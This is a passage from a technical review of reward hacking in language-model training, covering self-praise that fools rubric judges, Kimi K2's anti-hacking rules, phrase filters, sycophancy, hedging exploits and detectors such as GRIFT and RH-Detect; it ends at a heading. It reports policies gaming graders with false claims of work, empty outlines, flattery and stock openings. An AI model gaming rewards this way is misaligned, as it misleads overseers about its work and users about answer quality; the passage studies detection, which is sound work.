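The claims account for about half of the final score. Their share of the gain is less certain because the paper gives no starting score for this run. The closest figure is 0.416, the best score on held-out questions after supervised fine-tuning, with the same judge and a teacher model that could see the rubric. If the run started there, reinforcement learning raised the score by 0.414, slightly less than the 0.426 that regrading removed.

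That calculation probably overstates the share, because the starting answers may have contained such claims too. For example, if regrading lowered the starting score from 0.416 to 0.316, the real gain would be 0.404 − 0.316 = 0.088, and the claims would explain about 79% of the apparent gain.

Scores from a second judge suggest real improvement. Wang, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade every answer on a held-out set, again without credit for mere claims. Qwen2.5-3B's score rose from 0.606 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.682 after subsequent reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter version's score rose from 0.682 to 0.815. These scores come from a different judge and different questions, so they can't be combined with the figures above to calculate a share. But they make it unlikely that the policies learned only self-praise.

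The claims also weakened the training signal. By step 600, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of questions. On those questions, the rubric no longer scored an answer with a derivation higher than one that only claimed to have one.

The policy may have picked up the habit before reinforcement learning began. Its first training examples came from a larger model instructed to maximize the rubric score, and some of those answers may have mixed claims with real content. The larger model was also instructed not to mention the rubric, but the policy evidently did so later anyway.

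After the researchers removed the instruction to maximize the score, a new run produced the answer outlines described earlier. In one, the policy told the reader to discuss how defragmenting a solid-state drive affects performance, but didn't discuss it. The judge gave this answer 30 out of 30. A list of self-praising phrases would miss it, because it contains none.

Other rubric training has run into the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues, whose models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader. He and colleagues proposed adding rubric criteria that penalize this.

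### Writing the exceptions into the judge's instructions

*OPD Before RL* includes the full prompt for GPT-4o-mini. For each criterion, the judge decides whether an ordinary grader would mark it as met, and whether it would still be met without shortcuts. A script checks that each quotation matches the answer exactly. The first column below lists the shortcuts in the prompt. The other columns give a suggested text rule for each shortcut and an honest answer that the rule could flag by mistake.

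| Shortcut | Possible text rule | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the rubric, grader or score | Word list | An answer to a question about grading |
| Claims to be correct, complete or long enough | Phrase list | A true statement of the word count the user asked for |
| Lists what to include but never supplies it | Count of bullet points starting with "Discuss" or "Provide" | A set of instructions the user requested |
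| Copies a criterion's wording without the substance | Share of the rubric's phrases found in the answer | A good answer that needs the same technical terms |
| Repeats text to look thorough | Repeated n-grams | A solution that restates an equation |

The prompt covers several of these false alarms by telling the judge not to penalize requested advice, completed derivations, headings or ordinary mistakes. The judge can withdraw credit for a criterion only if it has high confidence and the shortcut is clear. A self-praising sentence must not cancel real evidence elsewhere in the answer.

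Similar instructions could apply from the start of training. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tells its judge not to reward confident wording, length, headings or the number of examples by themselves. Extra content counts only if it is correct, relevant and not repetitive, and a short answer that meets the criterion is not penalized. These instructions cover new wording that a phrase list would miss. But they depend on the judge following them, so a phrase count is still useful as an independent check.

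### Kimi K2's two rules

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, wrote rules against both kinds of praise into the training of its Kimi K2 model. According to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), the model acts as its own critic on tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing. It compares pairs of its own answers against several sets of criteria. One set is meant to eliminate reward hacking and consists of two rules:

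- An answer must not begin with a compliment to the user or about the question, such as "Good question!"
- An answer must not explain why it is good or how it fulfilled the request. Describing its content is allowed.

Kimi K2's critic applies the rules by judgement, although they are short enough to turn into phrase lists. Even when the developers mark a rule as mandatory, the critic can weigh it against its other preferences. A separate criterion covers unwarranted flattery anywhere in the answer, including flattery after the opening sentence, which a rule about openings would miss.

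For tasks with precise instructions, the developers use code to check requirements such as length. They also check for answers that falsely claim to have followed the instructions. These false claims are similar to the exploit in the science run, though the judge there was grading scientific content.

The report doesn't give the number of answers that broke either rule, or compare training with and without the rules. Readers therefore can't tell from it how much reward the phrases earned, or whether banning them improved the answers.

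The developers warn that their criteria may favor answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, so the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. They give two reasons. One criterion favors a single, definite answer when the user asks for a choice, and the rules against reward hacking prohibit self-assessment, disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong".

But neither of the two published rules bans hedging. The critic may have had further instructions, or it may have treated any comment on the answer's reliability as self-assessment. If it did the latter, a rule against boasting also discouraged useful warnings. "This guide covers every tax exemption" and "This guide may not cover this year's changes" both evaluate the answer, but only the second gives the reader a reason to check something. A safer rule would apply only to favorable comments about the answer.

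### Giving flagged answers a score of zero

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, use a rule of that kind. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, on rubrics for tasks that included creative writing and emotional support. In early runs, they looked through answers with unusually high rewards and sorted the recurring tricks into types. They then wrote a filter for later stages of training, with these patterns:

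| What the filter looks for | Wording that matches |
|---|---|
| A first sentence that praises the user's question | "This is a great question." |
| "This", "above" or "current", then "response" or "content", then praise | "This response is comprehensive." (invented) |
| A note that praises the answer's completeness, structure or sources | "Note: This response has been organized according to the latest guidelines" |
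| A bold label with praise for the answer | "Tone", in bold, followed by a claim that the response is objective |

The first pattern matches only when a word of praise is applied to the right target. It doesn't match "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field", which praises the topic, although a simple search for "interesting" would flag that sentence.

The published version of this filter is a prompt for a language model, although the paper calls it deterministic. The model has to isolate the first sentence, look for praise, then search the rest of the answer. Two runs of the prompt could give different results for the same text, which could not happen with code that uses a fixed word list.

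Any match reduces the entire reward to zero, which is harsher than regrading. The invented pH answer would score zero, although its first sentence is correct and earned 0.43 points on the second grading. The argument for a harsh penalty is that the policy can easily avoid it, since deleting "Great question!" removes no information.

Under GRPO, a phrase is also easier to remove if the penalty starts while some answers still lack it. If every answer in a group contains a banned phrase, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from comparing them. With 75.2% of answers flagged, this would happen in about 10% of groups of eight if the flags were spread at random (0.752⁸ ≈ 0.10). The proportion would be higher if some prompts attracted more self-praise than others.

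Huang, Zhuang and colleagues report that the filter made training more stable and prevented the sudden jumps in reward that had ended earlier runs, but they give no figures for this. The final model averaged 70.5 on seven writing, emotional-intelligence and instruction-following benchmarks, up from 65.3 before training, though the rubrics and training data also contributed to the gain.

A strict ban on these phrases will sometimes punish the right answer. If a teacher asks whether "Why did the Roman Republic fall?" is a good exam question, the reply may well begin with "Yes, this is a good question", because that is what the teacher asked. Likewise, an editor who asks whether a draft meets a set of requirements needs sentences about how it meets them. Developers could exempt such requests or send the flagged answers for regrading.

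### Agreement without stock phrases

A policy can flatter users without opening with a compliment. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) studies how tag questions such as "right?" affect sycophancy in 106 language models. It cites OpenAI's documentation of the withdrawal and of a later training reward meant to reduce sycophancy.

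Praise for a paper is a good test for a phrase list. Suppose a chatbot replies, "Yes. The argument is careful and the experiments support it." The reply praises the paper, but not the question or the reply itself, so neither part of the filter above should match. Whether it is flattery depends on whether the experiments support the argument, which a phrase list can't check.

Lamparth and colleagues found that a length rule would miss much of this agreement too. They studied 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault in every case. A language model labeled whether each answer endorsed the poster's behavior.

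Answers that endorsed the author were on average 124.5 characters (roughly 20 words) shorter, after adjusting for the model and the prompt (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). A rule that flags long answers would therefore tend to flag the wrong ones, those that didn't endorse the author. The endorsements may be shorter because agreeing with people takes less explanation than telling them they were wrong.

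Flagging short answers wouldn't work much better, since many things can shorten an answer by 20 words. The result also depends on how the models express their view. When the researchers asked separately for a simple verdict on who was at fault, answers paired with verdicts in the author's favor were only 15 characters shorter, and the interval included zero.

A length penalty might encourage agreement if agreeing takes fewer words. The length-penalty experiment described earlier tested this by having the user challenge the policy's answers. Without a length penalty, 58% of the policy's correct answers became wrong after the challenge, compared with 65% under the moderate penalty and 60% under the strongest. These differences were not statistically significant, so the test found no clear increase in sycophancy. However, giving up a correct answer under pressure is different from siding with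 someone in a quarrel, and the policies were not tested on the Reddit conflicts.

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) collected 8,830 answers from eight versions of Google's Gemini to prompts designed to invite sycophancy. Longer answers received slightly higher sycophancy ratings overall, but lower ratings when users sought praise, so no single length threshold would suit both kinds of prompt.

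In the same study, demands for praise of the user's intelligence or abilities produced the most sycophantic answers, averaging 3.27 on a scale from 1 to 5. An instruction to put truth before agreement and challenge false premises cut this to 1.28 without banning any phrases, though it applied only when the models wrote their answers and did not change their training. A Gemini model also scored the answers. The human checks came from five raters, including Keough and three family members, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

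### Comparing two answers

A fixed rule can detect some of this agreement by comparing two answers. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tests ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models with pairs of prompts that describe the same conflict from opposite sides. A model counts as morally sycophantic on a pair if it tells both narrators they were not at fault.

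For example, two roommates might each ask a chatbot about an unpaid electricity bill. If it tells each roommate that the other is to blame, it has contradicted itself. The rule compares only the two verdicts, so it doesn't need a list of flattering words or a judge, and it works equally well whether the chatbot is warm or curt.

The rule makes mistakes when nobody is at fault, because clearing both people may then be right. It also works only if each answer gives a clear verdict. To use it in training, a developer would have to write the second version of each conflict and keep the pairs together. A phrase list takes less work, because it can check any answer on its own.

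### Truthful answers that begin with "Unfortunately"

A repeated opening can be an exploit even when it contains no praise. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained models on conversations where the system prompt contained sensitive facts, which truthful answers disclosed and deceptive answers concealed. The reward model learned from simulated preferences that usually favored lies a detector missed and rejected lies it caught.

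GPT-4o then searched batches of the trained policies' answers for odd text and repeated templates. The Llama models had only mild habits, such as opening with "Certainly" or closing with an offer of more information. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". Many of these answers were truthful. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had learned an opening that earned high rewards whatever came next.

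One of the paper's test conversations shows why the opening can't serve as a sign of deception. An activist asks how plans for a protest are going. According to the system prompt, the activist's personal data has leaked to the company they are protesting against. An honest answer could begin, "Unfortunately, I must inform you that your data may have leaked." A deceptive answer could also begin with "Unfortunately, I must inform you" but warn about police patrols and leave out the leak.

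If the reward model gives extra points for an opening such as "Unfortunately", that opening is an exploit even in a truthful answer. The disclosure after it is still useful, and a developer who gave a score of zero to every answer beginning with "Unfortunately" would discourage the disclosure too. Scoring the same answer with and without the opening would show how much reward it adds.

A fixed list would catch "Unfortunately" only if a developer had thought to add it, and few would. Counting how often answers in a batch share the same first few words can reveal a template without anyone knowing its wording beforehand. If 3% of the starting model's answers share an opening and 95% do after training, the change deserves attention whatever the words are. The count should compare answers to similar prompts, since a batch of questions about rejected applications will contain more bad news.

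## Hedging phrases, which most reward models mark down

A phrase list can flag "perhaps" as easily as "Great question!", but a hedge is a reward exploit only if it raises the reward. Hedges usually lower the scores that reward models give to answers to factual questions. Hedging has raised other kinds of reward, which penalize wrong claims or credit broad coverage without penalizing vagueness enough.

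### A 2024 test of plain, certain and doubtful openings

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested the OpenAssistant reward model, listed as DeBERTa in earlier tables, on 183 question–response pairs. The questions asked for the capitals of various countries, and the responses used 30 common openings.

| Type of opening | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's" | 4.03 |
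| Certain | "I'm 100% certain it's" | 0.82 |
| Doubtful | "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | −1.86 |

Expressions of certainty also scored lower than plain wording. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and doubtful openings means the plain one should win 99.7% of the time. But the paper describes the responses as openings only, with no capital named, and the gap may be smaller for complete answers.

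Zhou and colleagues also counted these expressions in four preference datasets used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. A hedged text was therefore chosen about 47% of the time, a difference of only 0.12 points in a Bradley–Terry reward. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In pairwise comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

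The counts can't establish the researchers' conclusion that people are biased against uncertainty, because hedged answers may also be worse answers. In the same paper, nine language models answered multiple-choice questions, mostly under instructions to express their certainty. Their hedged answers were right 32% of the time and their confident ones 53%. Raters who cared only about accuracy would also have rejected more of the hedged answers.

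### What readers do with a hedge

Raters may mark hedges down even when hedges help people make decisions. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a game about obscure capital cities. In each round, participants saw an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for choosing to look it up.

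In one version, the AI hedged only when it was wrong, and participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In another, it expressed certainty about five wrong answers early in the game. Participants chose correctly 76% of the time in the early rounds and 86% later, after the AI had stopped making this mistake. In a third, the AI hedged on five correct answers instead, and participants chose correctly 66% of the time in the early rounds and 98% later.

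Unnecessary hedges therefore did more damage at first, but the effect of misplaced certainty lasted longer. Only 25 people played each version, and the AI's hedges were far more reliable than a real model's would be. Still, the game shows how a reward that discourages every hedge could remove information that readers use.

### Five reward models and four possible answers

*One Bias After Another* repeated the test in 2026 with complete answers and newer reward models. Each answer began with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The researchers argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers.

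The table applies this ranking to a question about the capital of Australia. Both sets of scores are invented, but the second set shows the order that the tested models often produced.

| Answer | Scores in the recommended order | Scores that penalize hedging |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is Canberra. | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra. | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Sydney. | 1.0 | 0.0 |
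| The answer is Sydney. | 0.0 | 1.5 |

The middle columns of the next table show how often each model ranked a hedged answer above a direct wrong one on MMLU. The last column shows how much accuracy fell, averaged over four datasets, when only the correct answer contained the hedge.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong | Hedged correct beats direct wrong | Loss of accuracy, in points |
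|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.6% | 46.0% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.9% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 55.6% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 56.8% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 46.3% | 27.1 |

The average loss was 22.6 percentage points. DeBERTa had the smallest loss, which suggests that the 2024 test of bare openings exaggerated how much it penalizes hedging. The researchers report that all five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, which holds for 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception is AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a dataset with believable wrong answers, where it scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time. The test used only one hedge, so a shorter one such as "probably" might cause a smaller loss.

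These preferences affect when a policy should hedge to maximize its reward. If its answer has probability p of being correct, adding the hedge pays on average when:

(1 − p) × [r(hedged wrong) − r(direct wrong)] > p × [r(direct correct) − r(hedged correct)]

With the first set of invented scores, both brackets equal 1, so hedging raises the expected reward when the policy is less than 50% likely to be right. With the second set, the left bracket is −1.5, so hedging never raises the expected reward, and even a policy that was certain to be wrong would score higher by sounding sure.

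The recommended ranking can still encourage too much hedging, because the sizes of the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. If a hedged correct answer scored 2.9 instead of 2.0, the order would be the same, but hedging would score higher on average whenever the probability of being correct was below about 91%. The policy would then hedge even on answers that were likely to be correct.

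### Where the penalty comes from and how to reduce it

The researchers reduced the bias by removing a direction for hedging from each model's activations, as they had done for length. Afterwards, hedging the correct answer changed accuracy by less than four points in every model, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

On questions where the corrected models had ranked the unhedged answers properly, they still preferred direct correct answers. On questions they had got wrong, they usually preferred the hedged version of the correct answer. This pattern is sensible, but the researchers did not train a policy to see whether it would learn to hedge in the right places.

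A related experiment shows the risk of correcting too much. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well a reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with its ability to answer the question correctly. Removing the directions associated with confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preference for confidence evidently contained some useful information.

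Training data can also push a reward model towards hedging. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* trained one reward model on the polite pairs described earlier, in which the chosen answers contained more hedges. On separate test pairs, the model's preferences correlated with the difference in hedge counts at 0.26, up from 0.07 before this training. Some of that increase may be because the chosen answers were also longer.

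*RewardExplainer* (2026) may provide another exception. It examined 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B and listed "quantified uncertainty" among six features that a policy might exploit. A list of words like "perhaps" and "maybe" would miss quantified uncertainty such as "there is a 70% chance of rain."

Other parts of training can also push models to sound certain. Lamparth and colleagues identify stated confidence as one of the features most likely to change when developers correct for length, and it rose under their own length penalty. Kimi K2's developers warned that their rules against self-assessment could have a similar side effect.

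### A hedge penalty for image captions

Vague wording can pay when a judge counts mistakes. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to write long descriptions of images. Gemini 3 Pro compares each caption with a reference caption, lists the differences, and checks them against the image. One version of the reward is:

reward = 0.5 − 0.5 × (policy's errors − reference's errors) / (1.6 × number of differences)

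Each error counts for 1, 1.25 or 1.6, depending on its severity. Calling a red car orange is a major error, but if the policy writes "a red or orange car", the judge may find nothing false.

The judge's instructions address this by treating vague claims as errors when the image is clear, while allowing doubt when the image is ambiguous. The developers also added a word count as a safeguard. Its list covers four kinds of expression:

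| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Doubt | "possibly", "perhaps", "seems", "looks like", "might" |
| Approximation | "about", "around", "roughly", "some kind of" |
| Alternatives | "either X or Y", "X or Y" |
| Denied certainty | "not clearly", "not entirely sure", "hard to tell" |

The rule for alternatives looks for "or" between nouns, colors or numbers, with a filter for harmless uses such as "a poster advertising a film or concert". A caption gets one free hedge for every full 90 words. Every hedge beyond that multiplies the reward by e^−0.1:

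reward after penalty = reward × exp(−0.1 × excess hedges)

One excess hedge multiplies the reward by 0.905, two by 0.819 and five by 0.607. A 200-word caption can have two hedges without penalty, so one with five hedges has three in excess and keeps about 74% of its reward.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the judge finds four differences, the reference has no errors, and the policy is unsure about the car's color. A correct guess leaves the reward at 0.5, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.375. If the policy names both possible colors, the judge accepts the wording, and this is its first excess hedge, the reward is 0.452. Hedging then has a higher expected reward than guessing if the chance of guessing correctly is below about 62%, which seems reasonable. With eight differences, the threshold drops to about 24%, and with eleven or more, hedging never has the higher expected reward. The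 penalty's effect therefore depends on how many differences the judge lists, which has little to do with whether the policy's doubt is justified.

The model trained with the penalty wrote 0.89 hedges per 100 words, compared with 1.75 without it. In a 200-word caption, that is 1.8 hedges instead of 3.5, just under the allowance of two. Accuracy hardly changed. Over 160 images, false claims fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80.

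The experiment shows that the penalty reduces hedging, but the paper doesn't report how often the model hedged before reinforcement learning or how much reward the extra hedges earned. We therefore can't tell how much of the reward gain came from hedging.

### Search queries with several meanings

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, describe an exploit in a video search engine. Their model rewrites a user's query, using the last video the person watched as context. A relevance model then scores the new query against videos that users clicked (S₊), videos they saw but ignored (S₋), and random videos (Sᵣ). The original reward was:

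reward = (S₊^1.1 / S₋) × (S₊ / Sᵣ)^0.05

The policy began adding clauses that named several things the user might want. To use an invented example, it might have expanded "jaguar speed" to "jaguar speed animal or car or fastest comparison". The relevance model slightly favored queries that shared words with a video, and the clicked videos covered a wider range of intentions than the ignored ones, so the extra words raised S₊ more than S₋. If S₊ rose from 0.40 to 0.44 and S₋ from 0.30 to 0.31, the first part of the reward would rise by about 7%.

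The system also cut queries off at 30 tokens before scoring them, so nothing after that point could affect the reward. Wen and colleagues noticed the problem because queries grew longer and hit the limit more often while the reward measures kept improving.

They fixed it by adding two small length penalties to the reward instead of using a list of hedges. One penalty applies to queries over 25 tokens and the other to queries that reach the limit. Together, they take about 3% off the reward of a 30-token query. In a comparison on the same week of training data, the penalties cut the average query from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens and the share that reached the limit from 82% to 38%.

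The average score on clicked videos also rose, from 0.374 to 0.394, which is surprising if the added clauses were raising this score. The comparison used only one training run of each kind, and the paper doesn't count the clauses, so their share of the reward gain is unknown.

In both systems, a policy can cover several possibilities without losing much reward for the wrong ones. "Red or orange" is safe if the car is either color, and a query with three meanings can match videos about any of them. However, a reward model that compares whole answers can mark down the same wording as unhelpful or unsure. Words that express doubt are also an unreliable sign of this exploit, since the invented query contains none.

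### How word lists misfire

Even a list designed for ordinary prose produces errors. One example is the lexicon van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* to study how models explain their verdicts on personal conflicts. They weren't training a policy, but they published their matching rules in unusual detail.

The list contains "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear" and "uncertain", plus any word that starts with "seem" or "appear". The program ignores a match if a negative word such as "not" or "never" occurs among the three words before it. It doesn't exclude quotations. These invented sentences show what follows from the rules:

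| Sentence | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| You may keep the deposit. | Counted | "May" gives permission |
| You wrote, "Maybe I overreacted." | Counted | The doubt is the user's |
| He appeared at the door without calling. | Counted | "Appeared" means "arrived" |
| There is no way that anyone in the room could have known. | Counted | "No" is too far from "could" |
| She did not call, perhaps because she was ill. | Ignored | "Not" applies to "call" |
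| I'm not entirely sure, but I think you were wrong. | Not matched | None of the words is on the list |
| The lease is unclear about who pays. | Counted | The statement may be exactly right |

The "not entirely sure" sentence uses the same hedge that lowered accuracy by 22.6 points in *One Bias After Another* when correct answers contained it. The caption list would catch this hedge, but the list also includes "about" and "around", so it could count "people sitting around a table" as vague unless the code makes an exception.

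Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their list handles longer expressions poorly and doesn't distinguish between a word's different meanings. They left quotations in because these were rare in their data, but they might not be rare in the output of a model that summarizes emails.

Reading a sample of matches can catch some mistakes before training. The researchers considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but they read 200 examples and found that none expressed uncertainty. About two thirds were direct judgements such as "Your reaction is reasonable". Each word was common enough in their 15 million words of text that counting it would have added at least 24,000 false matches.

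Zhou and colleagues built a longer list of 105 expressions of doubt. They checked random samples of 100 matches and revised the rules over six rounds until accuracy passed 90%. They warn that the list may need changes for other kinds of text.

### Telling an exploit from honest doubt

Matching hedging phrases more accurately can't determine whether a hedge is justified. In the multiple-choice test by Zhou and colleagues, 68% of the hedged answers were wrong, so a rule that penalized all those hedges would mostly have penalized useful warnings. Some hedges on the correct answers were probably justified too, since a model guessing among four options is right 25% of the time.

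Before adding a hedge penalty, a developer can score the same answers with and without the hedges. If the hedges lower the reward, training already pushes the policy to drop them, and a penalty would make overconfidence worse. Monitoring for a fall in hedging on wrong answers is more useful in that case.

If the hedges raise the reward, questions with known answers can show whether the policy is exploiting them. Here is an invented case in which half of each model's answers are correct:

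| Model | Correct answers with a hedge | Wrong answers with a hedge | All answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Trained policy A | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Trained policy B | 10% | 80% | 45% |

A hedge count would flag both trained policies equally. Policy A hedges as often when it is right as when it is wrong, so its hedges no longer help readers decide which answers to check. Policy B now hedges on twice as many of its mistakes as it did before training, without hedging more on its correct answers. A penalty on the overall hedge rate would discourage both changes.

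## Surface rules tested against labelled exploits

The most direct way to check a surface rule, such as a hedge count, is to run it on answers already labelled as exploits or honest attempts. Few papers do this, and their results depend on the type of exploit.

### Answers that contain no mathematics

Rules work best when the exploit has a recognizable form. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies answers that contain no mathematical work but that a model judge may still mark correct, such as gibberish or the words "Final Decision: Yes" in bold. Its detectors treat an answer as an ordinary attempt if its final answer box is not empty, or if it has at least three digits or two mathematical expressions. They check the remaining answers against a fixed list of exploit types.

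Two annotators labelled 150 answers without seeing the detectors' results, and their labels matched those results for every answer. The detectors also flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions to math problems.

Both tests are easier to pass than they sound. The annotators applied the same definitions as the detectors, and most reference solutions contain enough digits or formulas to pass automatically. Even a perfect result on 150 answers is consistent with an error rate of about 2%. Because of the exemption for digits and formulas, gibberish followed by three digits would also count as an ordinary attempt.

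### Length when the model copies or guesses

Length rules are much worse at catching exploits that don't involve style. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared the lengths of exploiting and honest answers in two settings where the reward depended only on the final answer.

In the math setting, each prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID. The researchers then replaced this ID with a wrong answer. They labelled the model's answer an exploit if it was right only with the correct ID, and honest if it was right with either. The other setting used AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions from the US law school admission test, where a model can pick the right option by luck. GPT-5 read the reasoning and labelled correct answers with faulty reasoning as exploits.

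| Setting and training step | Label | Answers | Characters | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, step 5 | Exploit | 109 | 1,538 | 299 | 32.5 |
| Math, step 5 | Honest | 261 | 1,461 | 288 | 29.5 |
| Math, step 10 | Exploit | 69 | 1,417 | 282 | 26.6 |
| Math, step 10 | Honest | 325 | 1,496 | 292 | 28.2 |
| AR-LSAT, step 5 | Exploit | 226 | 2,382 | 441 | 56.4 |
| AR-LSAT, step 5 | Honest | 32 | 2,263 | 431 | 54.6 |
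| AR-LSAT, step 10 | Exploit | 201 | 2,223 | 410 | 51.7 |
| AR-LSAT, step 10 | Honest | 47 | 2,171 | 394 | 50.4 |

Word counts don't separate exploits from honest answers. The averages differ by about 4% at most, and in math the difference changes direction. Exploits were 11 words longer than honest answers at step 5 and 10 words shorter at step 10. The paper gives only averages, so readers can't calculate a rule's precision. But gaps this small could separate the groups only if answers within each group were almost identical in length.

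This result shows that a length rule is not a general detector of cheating. Length rules may still catch padding, which a policy had no reason to produce here because extra words earned no reward.

GRIFT, the researchers' own method, calculates how training on an answer would change some of the model's weights, then sorts answers into two clusters by the direction of that change. A stronger model reads 16 answers from each cluster to decide which one contains the exploits. At step 5 in math, GRIFT had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.77, compared with 0.58 for clustering the text itself. It took about 2.8 minutes per answer, whereas counting words takes almost no time.

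### Verbosity padding in RH-Detect

A fairer test of surface rules would use exploits that do involve style. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets into a benchmark of 92,761 rows with six categories of exploit. One category, output style gaming, covers tricks with keywords, formatting and length, but its only subcategory in the reported experiments is verbosity padding.

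The label covers more than its name suggests. Many of its examples come from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of tasks whose prompts include a flawed metric. One task is to write a recommendation letter that will be scored partly on positive words. The exploit is to add superlatives, which need not make the letter much longer. Other examples come from a set of answers to literary questions, whose labels nobody had verified. Researchers prompted models to write the exploits in both datasets, so these exploits may differ from those that a policy learns in training.

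Quan and colleagues report no length or keyword baseline, so the benchmark can't yet show how well a surface rule would do. They tested general language models, which read each prompt and answer and estimated the probability of reward hacking. The table shows accuracy by category for the five models that judged all the data.

| Detector | Verbosity padding | Rewriting the grading code | Passing a test without solving the task | Interfering with the test environment | Deception |
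|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.3% | 99.1% | 90.5% | 72.1% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 94.7% | 99.7% | 91.7% | 67.4% | 92.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.3% | 99.4% | 86.8% | 72.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90.8% | 98.2% | 78.8% | 53.7% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66.2% | 57.8% | 85.6% | 79.1% | 90.4% |

For the four stronger models, verbosity padding was easier to judge than any other category except rewritten grading code. The column on test environments is unreliable because it covers at most 43 examples. GPT-5 Nano did badly on padding, partly because it flagged too many clean answers (35% across all categories).

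The models had an advantage over a text rule because they could read the flawed metric in the prompt and check whether the answer catered to it. They may also have relied on differences in style unrelated to cheating, a possibility Quan and colleagues say they can't rule out. A word-count baseline would help show how much such differences matter.

In another experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-4B to detect exploits and measured how often it ranked an exploit above a clean answer. When the training data included every source, it did so 99.7% of the time on new examples. When they left School of Reward Hacks out of training and tested on it, the figure was 73%, lower than the 87% the model achieved before training. The training evidently taught it cues that didn't carry over to the unseen source.

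### How precision changes during training

About half of the answers in those tests were exploits. The proportion is usually much lower early in training, which reduces precision. In this invented example, a rule catches 80% of exploits and wrongly flags 4% of honest answers. Each row describes 1,000 answers.

| Stage of training | Exploits | Exploits flagged | Honest answers flagged | Precision | Exploits missed |
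|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 25 | 20 | 39 | 34% | 5 |
| Middle | 250 | 200 | 30 | 87% | 50 |
| Late | 750 | 600 | 10 | 98% | 150 |

The general formula, with p for the proportion of exploits, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate, is:

precision = p·h / [p·h + (1 − p)·f]

Early in training, two thirds of the rule's flags are wrong, so scoring every flagged answer zero would mostly punish honest answers. Regrading the flagged answers, as with the self-praising science answers described earlier, would be safer. Late in training, almost every flag is right, but the rule misses 150 exploits.

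Even when single flags are unreliable, their total can give a warning. With no exploits, the rule would flag about 40 answers in 1,000. In the early row it flags 59, an increase that is only just larger than chance would usually produce. A developer who knows h and f can also estimate the proportion of exploits:

p = (proportion flagged − f) / (h − f) = (0.059 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) = 2.5%

Both formulas assume that h and f stay fixed, but training can change them. If honest answers also grew longer and the false-alarm rate rose to 40%, precision in the late row would fall from 98% to 86%. A penalty can also lower the hit rate by teaching the policy to reword its exploits.

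The same arithmetic applies to the RH-Detect models. Gemini's accuracy and 2.2% false-alarm rate imply that it caught about 89% of exploits, with a precision of about 98%. If only 2.5% of answers were exploits, its precision at the same rates would be about 51%, and GPT-5 Nano's would fall from about 72% to 6%.

Preference data also show that a strong association doesn't guarantee high precision. In the factuality subset studied in *UNMASK* (2026), the odds of being preferred were 2.83 times as high for answers with Markdown headers, yet only 47% of those answers were preferred. These figures imply a rate of about 24% for answers without headers.

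### Finding when an exploit began

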